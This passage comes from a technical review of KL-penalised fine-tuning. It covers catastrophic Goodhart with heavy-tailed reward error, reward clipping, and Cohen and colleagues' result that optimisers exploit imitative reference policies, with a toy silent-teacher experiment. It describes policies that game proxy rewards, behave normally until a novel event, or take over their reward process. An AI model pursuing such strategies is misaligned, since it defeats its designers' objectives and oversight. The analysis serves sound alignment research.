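In all four environments, this method produced policies better than the reference, and it outperformed a baseline that used the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' occupancy penalties. The comparison favours this method, because the evaluator's judgements came from the true reward and so contained information about the omitted variable that the anchored policy never received. The reference also mattered less. The method matched or beat every alternative even when the reference was randomly initialised, whereas a penalty for leaving a random policy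 would be of little use.

### Language models that act through tools

Laidlaw and colleagues expected the choice between action-level and occupancy penalties to become important once developers trained language models over long conversations or with tools. A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of occupancy penalties on such agents. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often tool-using agents exploit flaws in tasks such as processing data and reconstructing files. It evaluates hardening the environment against exploits as a defence, but not penalising departures from a reference policy.

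Whether the two penalties would differ for these agents depends on how we define a state. If the state is the full transcript, including every tool reply, only one history can lead to it. The tool behaves the same way for both policies, so the probabilities of its replies cancel when we divide one policy's transcript probability by the other's. The summed action-level KL divergence therefore equals the KL divergence between occupancy measures, as it does for a single answer.

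The penalties differ if the state is something outside the transcript, such as the contents of a database. An agent could delete the same records with many different commands. A transcript penalty also applies to harmless changes in how the agent words its commands, while a penalty on the database's contents would apply only to the deletion. But to use a state penalty, designers would have to decide which parts of the world to monitor. A penalty based only on the database's contents would not change if the agent also exposed private data to outsiders.

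## Heavy-tailed error in the proxy

A penalty on states catches small changes in action that add up, but if it uses KL divergence, it still can't limit the mean of a heavy-tailed variable. The extreme values of such a variable become rare more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a familiar example. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out the consequences for anchoring.

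They split the proxy reward r into two parts:

r = V + X

V now stands for the true reward, and X is the error, the amount by which the proxy reward exceeds V. If a proxy omits a harm and is otherwise correct, the error equals the size of the harm. The hoaxes in the earlier recommender example earned 2 units of proxy reward and were worth −5 to the viewer, so their error was 7.

The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In catastrophic Goodhart, a policy earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward, but its true reward is no higher than the reference policy's.

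### Raising the mean at almost no cost

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that if a variable has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the reference, there are distributions that make its mean as high as you like while keeping the KL divergence from the reference as small as you like.

To prove it, shift the variable so that its reference mean is zero, and let q be the probability that it exceeds a high threshold t. Then:

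1. Pick any number c below t. Raise the total probability of outcomes above t from q to c/t, and scale down everything else to make room. Within each group, the relative odds stay the same.
2. The mean rises by (c/t − q) times the gap between the average above t and the average below it. This gap is more than t, so the rise is more than c − tq. Because the reference mean is finite, tq shrinks to zero as t grows, and the rise is at least about c.
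3. The KL divergence is (c/t) log[(c/t)/q] + (1 − c/t) log[(1 − c/t)/(1 − q)]. The second term goes to zero. The first is at most (c/t) log(1/q).
4. Under a heavy tail, q is eventually larger than e^(−at) for every positive a, however small. So log(1/q) is eventually less than at, and the first term is less than ac. Since a can be as small as we like, the KL divergence goes to zero.

Since c was arbitrary, the mean can rise by any amount. Under an exponential tail, log(1/q) grows in proportion to t and the KL divergence in step 3 approaches c nats. Under a normal tail, the divergence grows without limit.

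Suppose that under the reference policy the proxy reward exceeds x with probability x^−3, for x of at least 1. Its mean is then 1.5, and its standard deviation is about 0.87. Outcomes above t average 1.5t, so setting c to 100 raises the mean by about 150.

| Threshold t | Probability above t, before | Probability above t, after | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10^9 | 10% | 1.75 | 10^7 |
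| 10,000 | 1 in 10^12 | 1% | 0.22 | 10^8 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10^15 | 0.1% | 0.027 | 10^9 |

In the last row, the policy matches the reference 99.9% of the time and its average reward is a hundred times higher. The expected reward minus β × KL has no maximum for any positive β, however large, because the reward term can grow while the penalty shrinks. The reweighting formula for π* also fails because its constant Z is infinite.

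### Which penalties the construction defeats

The chi-squared divergence grows down the table as the KL divergence shrinks. By the Cauchy–Schwarz limit, raising this reward's mean by 150 requires a chi-squared of at least (150/0.87)², or about 30,000. This protection depends on the reward having finite variance. If the tail probability were x^−1.5, the mean would still be finite but the variance would not. Raising the mean by 150 would then take a chi-squared of only about 0.25 at a threshold of 10^8, and 0.0025 at 10^12, so limiting chi-squared would not prevent the construction either.

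A cap on the probability ratio works even when the variance is infinite. In the x^−3 example, a 0.1-quantilizer raises the mean only from 1.5 to 3.2. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the researchers' informal account, recommends such a cap when errors are heavy-tailed.

The three distances correspond to Rényi divergences of different orders. For an order α above 1, the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the reference average of w^α, divided by α − 1, where w is the probability ratio. It tends to the KL divergence as α falls to 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and tends to the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity. By Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, a bound on the divergence of order α limits the mean of any variable X for which |X|^(α/(α − 1)) has a finite reference average. With α = 2, X must have finite variance, while with α = 4 it needs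 only a finite average of |X|^(4/3), which the x^−1.5 tail has.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove finite reward limits of this kind for tails that shrink like exp(−x^θ), with θ between 0 and 1. Their experiments used either artificially heavy tails or token sequences chosen to attack the reward, and higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than KL penalties did.

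According to a later comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post in the same series, a chi-squared limit will probably help only if the reference policy is already capable, because the new policy can't reach any state exponentially more often than the reference does.

### From one number to a language model

Theorem 1 is about the distribution of a single number, while a penalty in training applies to a policy. Theorem 3 connects the two for language models. It assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and that each action has only one possible result, which holds because writing a token just adds it to the text.

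The proof multiplies the reference policy's probability of each text by a factor that depends only on the text's reward. Texts with the same reward keep their relative odds, so the KL divergence between the new and reference distributions of texts equals the divergence between their distributions of rewards. A language model with the right next-token probabilities can produce any distribution of texts, and the token-level divergences add up to the divergence between whole texts. A KL penalty on individual tokens is therefore as weak as one on whole texts.

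The paper's other theorems describe what happens to the true reward. Independence means that knowing an outcome's true reward gives no information about its error.

| Theorem | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The variable is light-tailed | A KL budget limits its mean, which returns to the reference value as KL goes to zero |
| 3 | The reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean and depends only on the finished text | Some policy has any mean reward you like at any positive KL, however small |
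| 4 | V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and r is continuous | Under the best KL-penalised policy, the mean of V rises without limit as β goes to zero |
| 5 | V and X are independent, X has a regular heavy tail, and V has a finite mean and a much lighter tail | Among outcomes with r of at least t, the mean of V returns to its reference value as t grows |
| 6 | V and X are independent, the tail of X is thinner than any exponential, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit | Among outcomes with r of at least t, the mean of V rises without limit as t grows |

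### No improvement, or unlimited harm

Theorems 2 and 3 together imply catastrophic Goodhart. If the true reward is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies have a very high proxy reward and a near-zero KL divergence from the reference policy, but their true reward stays near the reference mean.

The last row of the earlier table shows why. Only one outcome in a thousand is new, so if no outcome has a true reward more than 100 below the reference mean, the average true reward can fall by at most 0.1. Raising the threshold further shrinks this maximum loss toward zero.

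A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objects that "catastrophic" is the wrong word for ending up where you started. A developer might conclude that the worst case is harmless and optimise as hard as possible. The authors reply that they were alluding to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model completely loses an earlier skill. They add that the starting point can be bad. Training that leaves a language model no better aligned is a failure for its developer, and a very capable system acting at random could do irreversible damage.

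Omitted variables can also fare much worse than this, because a harm may not be light-tailed. Suppose that among outcomes with a proxy reward above t, the average harm is at least k times the average proxy reward, where k is positive. Under the policy in the last row, those outcomes have an average proxy reward of 150,000. Given their probability under that policy, overall average harm rises by about 150 times k, with a KL divergence of only 0.027 nats. Increasing c can make the harm arbitrarily large, and a high enough t keeps the KL divergence negligible. This is an inference from Theorem 1 that Kwa and colleagues do not state. It is consistent with their corollary, which says only that the true reward ends up no higher than under the reference. In the discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, they agree that if true reward and error are both heavy-tailed, almost any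 combination of the two is possible at a tiny KL divergence.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a related result for a different kind of optimiser, one that keeps the top fraction of outcomes by proxy reward, as a quantilizer does. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true reward, but its tail is thicker where the true reward is lower. As the selected fraction shrinks, the average true reward of the selected outcomes falls without limit, because extreme proxy values come mostly from where the error's tail is thickest, which here is among the worst outcomes.

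### Selecting the highest scores

Heavy-tailed error is a problem under selection as well as under KL penalties, as Theorems 5 and 6 show by modelling optimisation as selection. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed random variables is extremely large, it is usually because one of them is extreme. If the error has the heavier tail, nearly all the highest scores come from ordinary outcomes with very large errors.

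Kwa and colleagues illustrated this with best-of-n sampling on artificial numbers. They drew the true reward V from either a normal distribution or a slightly heavier-tailed one. Whenever the error had finite variance, they gave V twice its standard deviation. With normal errors, the true reward of the selected sample kept rising up to n = 65,536. They also paired each distribution of V with three moderately heavy-tailed errors, and in five of these six cases the true reward rose at first, then began to fall somewhere between n = 100 and n = 1,000. When the error was heavy-tailed enough to have infinite variance, the true reward never rose noticeably.

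A high correlation between proxy and true reward offers little protection when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a true reward between 0 and 1 and an independent error whose tail follows a power law, like the x^−3 example. As selection becomes stricter, the average true reward rises, then drops sharply and returns to where it started. They estimate that at a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about 49% of the outcomes can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and keeping only the top 1% without this risk requires a correlation of about 0.99995. These estimates assume small errors, so they are rougher at 0.9 than at 0.99.

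El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender in which past recommendations gradually change what a user asks for. The omitted variable is the strength of this habit, which the proxy greatly underestimates. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the correlation between proxy and true reward was 0.8. The algorithm with the highest proxy reward had a true reward of 986, while the highest true reward of any candidate was 56,539. The simulation had no reference policy or penalty. Its measure of satisfaction also has a very sharp peak where a recommendation matches the user's current taste almost exactly, so extreme values were likely from the start. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation suggestive, not compelling.

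### When light tails are enough

The reweighting formula explains Theorem 4, because its factor exp(r/β) equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. The true reward then has the same distribution as if the designers had optimised it directly with the same β. The error only adds to the KL divergence. If V and X are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of V rises by 1/β, and half of the total divergence comes from the increase in the error.

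Without independence the guarantee fails, even when the error looks harmless. Kwa and colleagues give this example:

- V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.
- If V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4.
- Otherwise, the error is zero.

The error averages zero at every level of V and has a light tail. But a very high proxy reward requires either a very high V with no error or an ordinary V with a large error. The second is far more common because the error's standard deviation is twice that of V. At a proxy reward of 10 or more, nearly every outcome has a V between −1 and 1.

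As the threshold rises, the average of V in this example approaches 1, rather than returning to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because an outcome with a V near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass. With either limit, the true reward stops improving however strong the optimisation is. The same happens under a KL penalty. With β at 0.1, the mean of V is about 0.9, whereas an independent error with the same variance of 4 would let it reach 10. Making the proxy more accurate for the best outcomes has removed the benefit of optimising it, because those outcomes no longer receive the large overestimates that ordinary ones do.

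Some kinds of dependence are less damaging. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study true rewards and errors that are jointly normal. If the true reward has the larger variance, it keeps rising as selection becomes stricter, whatever its correlation with the error. By the covariance rule, the true reward rises whenever its variance plus its covariance with the error is positive, which is guaranteed when its variance is larger than the error's. If the true reward V has variance 1, the error X has variance 4 and their correlation is −0.8, the sum is −0.6 and the true reward falls. Such a proxy is negatively correlated with the true reward even among ordinary outputs, where designers could notice the problem.

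They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to come with low true rewards. Selection then drives the true reward to its minimum, and faster when the error's tail is lighter. So a lighter tail is not always safer when the error depends on the true reward.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Strictly speaking, no language-model reward can be heavy-tailed, because a model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so some text has the highest score. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if its values become large enough and a heavy-tailed curve fits them over their actual range.

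Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy. The Pythia scores looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and included an outlier, though the researchers judged them consistent with a light tail.

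Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also used a search method that changes tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored about 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's texts. Its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in reward. Choosing the highest-scoring ordinary texts would gain far more for the same divergence. In the x^−3 example, by contrast, a divergence of 1.75 nats gives a gain of 150.

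These results suggest that the two models had light tails, but such a search covers a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. There is little later evidence. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports on 5,000 scores from a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, for each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. The upper tails closely matched a truncated normal distribution. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail index for every prompt, but its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the index describes how often scores come close to the maximum. A high value therefore does not mean a heavy tail in the sense of Theorem 1.

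Zhou (2026) found in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. The tail index is zero for an exponential tail and 1/a for a tail of the form x^−a. Zhou used a toxicity classifier to score the outputs of four language models on 30,000 prompts and obtained indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails. But the classifier's scores can't exceed 1, and the scores of toxic texts were clustered near that limit. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no limit, the indices fell to between −0.18 and 0. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.

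Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two tail indices requires about 1,570 extreme values from each distribution. The top 5% of the Llama texts in Kwa and colleagues' study contains only 800. Kwa and colleagues could therefore have missed a mildly heavy tail, but they should have seen one as heavy as x^−3 if it began within the range they sampled.

The larger problem for omitted variables is that these measurements are of the proxy, which can look light-tailed even when its error is heavy-tailed. If the proxy omits a heavy-tailed harm, the true reward has a heavy lower tail and the error has a matching upper tail, and the two cancel when added together to give the proxy. Kwa and colleagues describe this cancellation as possible but unusual. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider it realistic, since the tail of the error may depend mostly on how bad outcomes can get rather than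 on the measure designers choose.

For example, suppose the proxy reward r is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the harm is e^r, which is heavy-tailed. At the KL-penalised optimum, average harm is 2.7 times its reference level at 0.5 nats, 7.4 times at 2 nats, and 87 times at 10 nats. Because the optimiser follows a light-tailed proxy, the harm doesn't grow without limit at a negligible KL divergence. But it still grows exponentially with √KL, and measuring the proxy's tail would not reveal this.

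### Would training find such a policy?

Theorem 1 shows that these policies exist, but training may never reach them, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only outputs it has tried. In the table, outcomes above a threshold of 1,000 have a reference probability of one in a billion, and those above 100,000 are a million times rarer. The policies with the smallest KL divergence are therefore the hardest to discover by sampling from a policy close to the reference.

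Training could still get there gradually if moderately high rewards lead toward extreme ones. Kwa and colleagues built such a case by training Pythia 1B with PPO, using a reward model's score as the true reward. To make the proxy, they added an artificial, heavy-tailed error that grew with the number of times "the" appeared in an answer. The training software adjusted the penalty coefficient to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through, the answers were still reasonable but used "the" more often than usual. Later they consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed one billion, even though answers could not exceed 256 tokens.

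The KL penalty did not keep the answers coherent in this run, but the error was extremely steep and the researchers designed it to be easy to exploit. They report no comparison run without the penalty. They note that the outcome depends on the training settings and that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

Kwa and colleagues think that under the usual penalised objective, the KL divergence could shrink to zero, as in Theorem 1, but that the reward and the divergence are more likely to both keep growing, which would allow the true reward to improve. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the proxy reward is already large, a policy can make its exploits more severe and stay at the target by making them slightly rarer or by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers. They argue that lowering quality sacrifices less proxy reward,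 so the true reward would end up near its starting level.

In the discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one commenter argues that designers would notice the extreme outputs, because training has to produce some of them to reinforce them, and a reward thousands of times larger than usual is easy to flag. The authors had written that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the reference by watching its actions, and they changed "impossible" to "difficult". They still worry that future training methods might teach a system to pursue extreme rewards in situations it never visited, or might work in ways people can't inspect. For current methods the objection seems right, provided that someone looks at individual rewards, since an average KL divergence of 0.027 nats would not attract attention.

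### Clipping the reward

The simplest defence is to clip the reward, treating every score above some cap as equal to the cap. A bounded reward is light-tailed, so the construction in Theorem 1 no longer works. Clipping is common in reinforcement learning on Atari games, where researchers limit each change in score to between −1 and 1.

The effect of clipping the reward depends heavily on the cap. In the x^−3 example, suppose designers clip the reward at 10 and set β to 1. The share of outcomes that reach the cap rises from 0.1% under the reference policy to about 56% under the KL-penalised optimum. With a cap of 5, it rises from 0.8% to about 17%. If high scores come with an omitted harm, clipping removes the extra incentive for the most extreme outcomes but leaves a strong incentive to reach the cap. The ratio of the cap to β determines the strength of that remaining incentive.

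Designers also have to bound each reward separately. If they bound only the average, for example by passing the expected reward through an S-shaped function, a heavy tail lets the policy reach nearly the highest possible score with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues show that every near-optimal policy then stays close to the reference, and the true reward doesn't improve.

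Clipping can itself create an omitted variable. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. Large gains and losses matter a great deal in trading, but an agent with clipped rewards has no reason to distinguish a bad day from bankruptcy. Clipping works best when the extreme values are mostly error. If they reflect real differences in outcome, designers must either clip the reward and ignore those differences, or leave it unclipped and have an objective that KL divergence cannot control.

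### Overoptimisation without heavy tails

If reward models have light tails, Theorem 4 seems to predict that optimisation will keep improving the true reward, but Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rises and then falls. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the error depends on the true reward. Answers with unusually high errors may have features that the reward model scores highly but people actively dislike, such as invented details that sound impressive. They also consider it possible that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors when the open ones did not.

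Dependence seems the best explanation, because overoptimisation can occur without a heavy tail. The recommender with routine clips, documentaries and hoaxes had only three possible rewards, yet its viewers still ended up worse off as the penalty weakened. When people choose a proxy because it works in ordinary conditions, its errors are also unlikely to be independent. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives the example of smiling faces, which normally indicate happy people. In a world with far more artificial faces than people, the number of smiles would no longer measure happiness. That error isn't random noise, because it appears only after optimisation has changed the world.

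That post acknowledges that independence is a strong assumption, adopted to show that optimisation can fail even when the error is unrelated to the true reward. It treats failures caused by dependence as more important overall. A paper by the same researchers suggests looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences, so that an overrated answer is no worse than an ordinary one.

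## When the reference policy is a learned imitation of people

Every limit described so far is relative to the reference policy, so anchoring protects an omitted variable only as well as the reference does. A language model's reference stands in for the people whose writing it learned to predict. This works only if the reference gives a very low probability to things that people would not do.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that in situations it hasn't seen, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that people would never take, and that a strong optimiser would exploit that uncertainty.

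### Close to the imitator but far from people

Training an imitator on human behaviour reduces KL(people ‖ imitator), an average over the actions people take. This divergence is large if the imitator gives almost no probability to a common human action, but small if it gives a little probability to an action people never take. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the divergence is log(1/0.999), or about 0.001 nats.

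Designers need KL(optimised policy ‖ people) to be small instead. In this example, a policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from people, because it sometimes takes the action they never take. Cohen and colleagues use a case like this to prove that no degree of closeness to the imitator guarantees a finite divergence from the people it imitates.

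One wrong action in a thousand may be tolerable. The danger is that optimisation could make it routine.

### A single payment for a lasting change

A Bayesian imitator holds many hypotheses about how a person behaves, each with a weight. When it observes an action, it raises the weights of the hypotheses that predicted the action and lowers the weights of the others. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

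Suppose the reference policy imitates a teacher who normally leaves 10% of messages unanswered. When a new kind of situation comes up, it assigns 99.9% probability to the teacher carrying on as usual and 0.1% to the teacher never answering in this situation. Past data can't separate the two hypotheses, because they make the same predictions about everything that has happened so far. The table shows the penalty for an optimised policy that now stays silent every time.

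| Silent replies so far | KL cost of the latest (nats) | Total cost (nats) | Weight on "never answers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1% |
| 2 | 2.22 | 4.51 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.70 | 6.22 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 6.81 | 91% |
| 5 | 0.09 | 6.90 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 6.91 | 100% |

After a few silences, the imitator assigns a high probability to more of them, so each further silence adds little to the KL divergence. The total can never exceed log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, because the imitator gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 however long it lasts. Over 1,000 replies, that is 0.007 nats per reply. But the proxy reward keeps accumulating. If each silence earns 0.1 more than an ordinary reply and β is 1, the extra reward exceeds the maximum total penalty after 70 replies.

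This bound requires the imitator to treat the policy's own actions as evidence about the person. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) proposes the opposite rule for a similar imitator, which treats actions as interventions and updates its beliefs only on the world's responses to them. If the student's responses carried no information about the person, the weight on "never answers" would then stay at 0.1%, and the penalty for 1,000 silences would be about 2,300 nats. But such an imitator could be incoherent. If it didn't know whether a person writes in English or French, it would be just as uncertain at every word, and could mix the two languages. Language models normally condition on everything in the transcript, including their own words, so the table describes them better.

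### The formal result

Theorem 1 of the paper concerns an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction. This imitator considers every computer program that could be generating the person's actions, and gives a program n bits long a starting weight of 2^−n, so it favours simple explanations. The theorem also assumes:

- an event E that has never happened before and happens now
- a proxy reward U that a program can compute from the history of actions and observations
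- a target v below the highest expected proxy reward that any policy could achieve, according to the imitator's own model of the world.

Some policy then exceeds the target, and its KL divergence from the imitator over its whole remaining lifetime is less than

[K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d] × log 2

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, ξ is the probability the imitator gives to the history so far, and d is a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying by it, which makes the bound looser than the one its proof supports.

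The proof takes every program the imitator considers and adds an instruction to behave as before until E happens and then maximise U. This makes the program Δ bits longer, where Δ is the quantity in the square brackets. The altered program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so earlier data can't change this ratio. When E happens, programs that switch to maximising U therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight. As with the silent teacher, the penalty for acting as they do is at most log(1/2^−Δ) = Δ log 2.

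If Δ were 10 bits, the weight would be 1 in 1,024 and the limit 6.9 nats. A realistic program would be longer. At 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats, which is far more than developers would allow in one conversation but only 0.0007 nats per step over a million steps. Cohen and colleagues describe d as small without estimating it, so the theorem doesn't give designers a usable number. The theorem matters because the limit doesn't depend on how long the policy runs or how much human data the imitator has seen.

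More data helps only by making it harder to find a simple event that hasn't happened yet, and this difficulty grows extremely slowly. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the step count as the event. Reaching step one billion, for example, is new when it happens and takes very little code to describe. A policy that loses little by waiting can imitate people until such an event and save its whole KL budget for afterwards.

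The theorem shows that the resulting policy is harmful only if we also assume that getting nearly the maximum proxy reward is bad for whatever the proxy omits. Cohen and colleagues support this assumption partly with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. In Cohen and colleagues' main scenario, the omitted variable is human control, and the surest way to earn maximal reward is to take over the process that assigns it.

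Using total variation distance, which measures how much probability two policies place differently, can make matters worse. Only actions that maximise the proxy reward then become more likely, even if the reference copies people perfectly. Chi-squared, which limits rare events more tightly than KL does, would help with the silent teacher. A chi-squared budget of 1 would let the policy switch to permanent silence only about 3% of the time.

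### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by training a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's reference policy. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The proxy reward measured the student's mood but omitted whether the teacher was holding a sensible conversation.

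The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. This penalty stopped restraining the policy once it found a rewarding enough strategy, and a penalty large enough to restrain it kept it from learning anything. They then built a KL budget for the whole episode into the policy and raised it gradually during training to either 10 or 20 nats. They ran the 20-nat version three times and the 10-nat version four times, discarding one 10-nat run that earned much less reward than the others.

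The trained teachers mostly output nothing. The student tended to do the same, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, 0.5. As in the table for the silent teacher, the policy used most of its budget on the first few empty replies. With 20 nats it could also drop the blank lines between turns, which made room for more turns and more reward. With 10 nats it couldn't, and its replies were less consistently empty.

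So the policy gave up answering the student, and much of the variety of ordinary conversation went with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat policy | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat policy | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy against the 20-nat policy | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

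The experiment included no comparison policy trained without a KL limit, so it shows that these budgets failed to protect the conversation but not how much worse the conversation would have been without them.

The researchers then retrained the policies on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the KL divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. The researchers recommend that developers track the total divergence, since a low average per token can hide a permanent change in behaviour.

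Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e^10) real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy was further from people than from Mixtral. But nobody counted such conversations, and Mixtral learned from far more than classroom transcripts. Templates and badly formatted dialogues may contain long runs of empty lines. If so, Mixtral was imitating its data accurately, and the unwanted behaviour was already in the reference policy.

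### How far language models resemble the ideal imitator

The experiment doesn't test the whole theorem. Silence is simple, but not because it maximises the reward, so the claim that reward-maximising policies are simple remains untested. Cohen and colleagues say this, and add that both Mixtral and their training were too weak to show the failure in full.

Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, and a neural network doesn't keep a list of programs. There are still two reasons to expect some resemblance. The researcher Ilya Sutskever has argued that networks generalise well because they approximate the preference for short programs, and standard language models give every token some probability, so they never rule anything out completely. But a network could give strange behaviour much less probability than an ideal reasoner would, in which case a KL penalty would protect better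 than the theorem suggests.

Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is just extremely careful and open-minded reasoning about probabilities, so a problem that arises there should worry us more as models become more careful. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes a deliberate step in that direction at Google, where researchers trained language models to mimic the predictions of an optimal Bayesian model. If Cohen and colleagues are right, such training could make a model a better predictor but a less reliable reference policy.

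The paper's description of all leading language models as KL-regularised to a predictive base policy is out of date. According to course slides by Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed the KL term in 2026 to speed up reinforcement learning, and the report on Kimi K3 doesn't mention one in its training objective, though DeepSeek-R1 had kept a version of it. The argument doesn't apply to training without a KL term, but such training also lacks the term's protection against omitted variables.

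### Lowering the probabilities and asking for help

One proposed alternative is to replace the imitator with the pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the person gives. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person to choose.

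In the new situation, the usual teacher is silent 10% of the time and the hypothetical one is always silent, so the pessimistic imitator stays silent with probability 10%. It gives every answer zero probability, because under one hypothesis the teacher never answers. The other 90% of the time it asks the real teacher, and a single answer rules out that hypothesis.

If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any policy is then at least as far from the imitator in KL divergence as it is from the person. Keeping a policy within 10 nats of the imitator therefore keeps it within 10 nats of the person, which an ordinary imitator can't guarantee. The policy also can't take an action the person would never take, because the imitator gives that action zero probability.

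The imitator must learn only from the steps the person chose, as it does in the 2021 design. If it also treated the optimised policy's silences as evidence of how the person behaves, it would eventually assign little probability to the person being a usual teacher, and the penalty for silence would become small again.

A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. The chance that the true hypothesis ever stops counting as plausible is at most α divided by its starting weight w. To keep that chance at or below 1%, designers would have to set α to a hundredth of w, but they would have to guess w.

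### What the questions cost

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If A is the number of possible actions, the cubes of its probabilities of asking, summed over all time, have an expected total of at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³

If α shrinks in proportion to w, halving w makes this limit about sixteen times larger. In practice the imitator can stay far below the limit. In a toy example, it learned from a travel agent how to pass on the restaurant preferences of three fussy clients, starting with about half a million hypotheses about her. Over 32,768 steps it asked her about 487 times on average, or roughly 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation, and no client left in any of 20 runs. With equal starting weights, the theorem's limit for this case is about 10^50.

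Each answer from the agent ruled out many of the toy hypotheses. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the authors' informal account, describes a much harder case. Each wrong hypothesis errs on a single decision, different for each hypothesis, so every question eliminates only one of them. The number of questions then grows in proportion to 1/w, and w could be astronomically small for a realistic model of a person. Cohen agrees that his method does no better than this and that the bound he proved is worse. But he considers the case unrealistic because he expects most wrong hypotheses to fail early and in large groups. Whether enough of them would do so is still an open question.

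More immediately, nobody knows how to build a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important possibility. The guarantee also requires the true description of the person to be among the hypotheses, which may never hold exactly.

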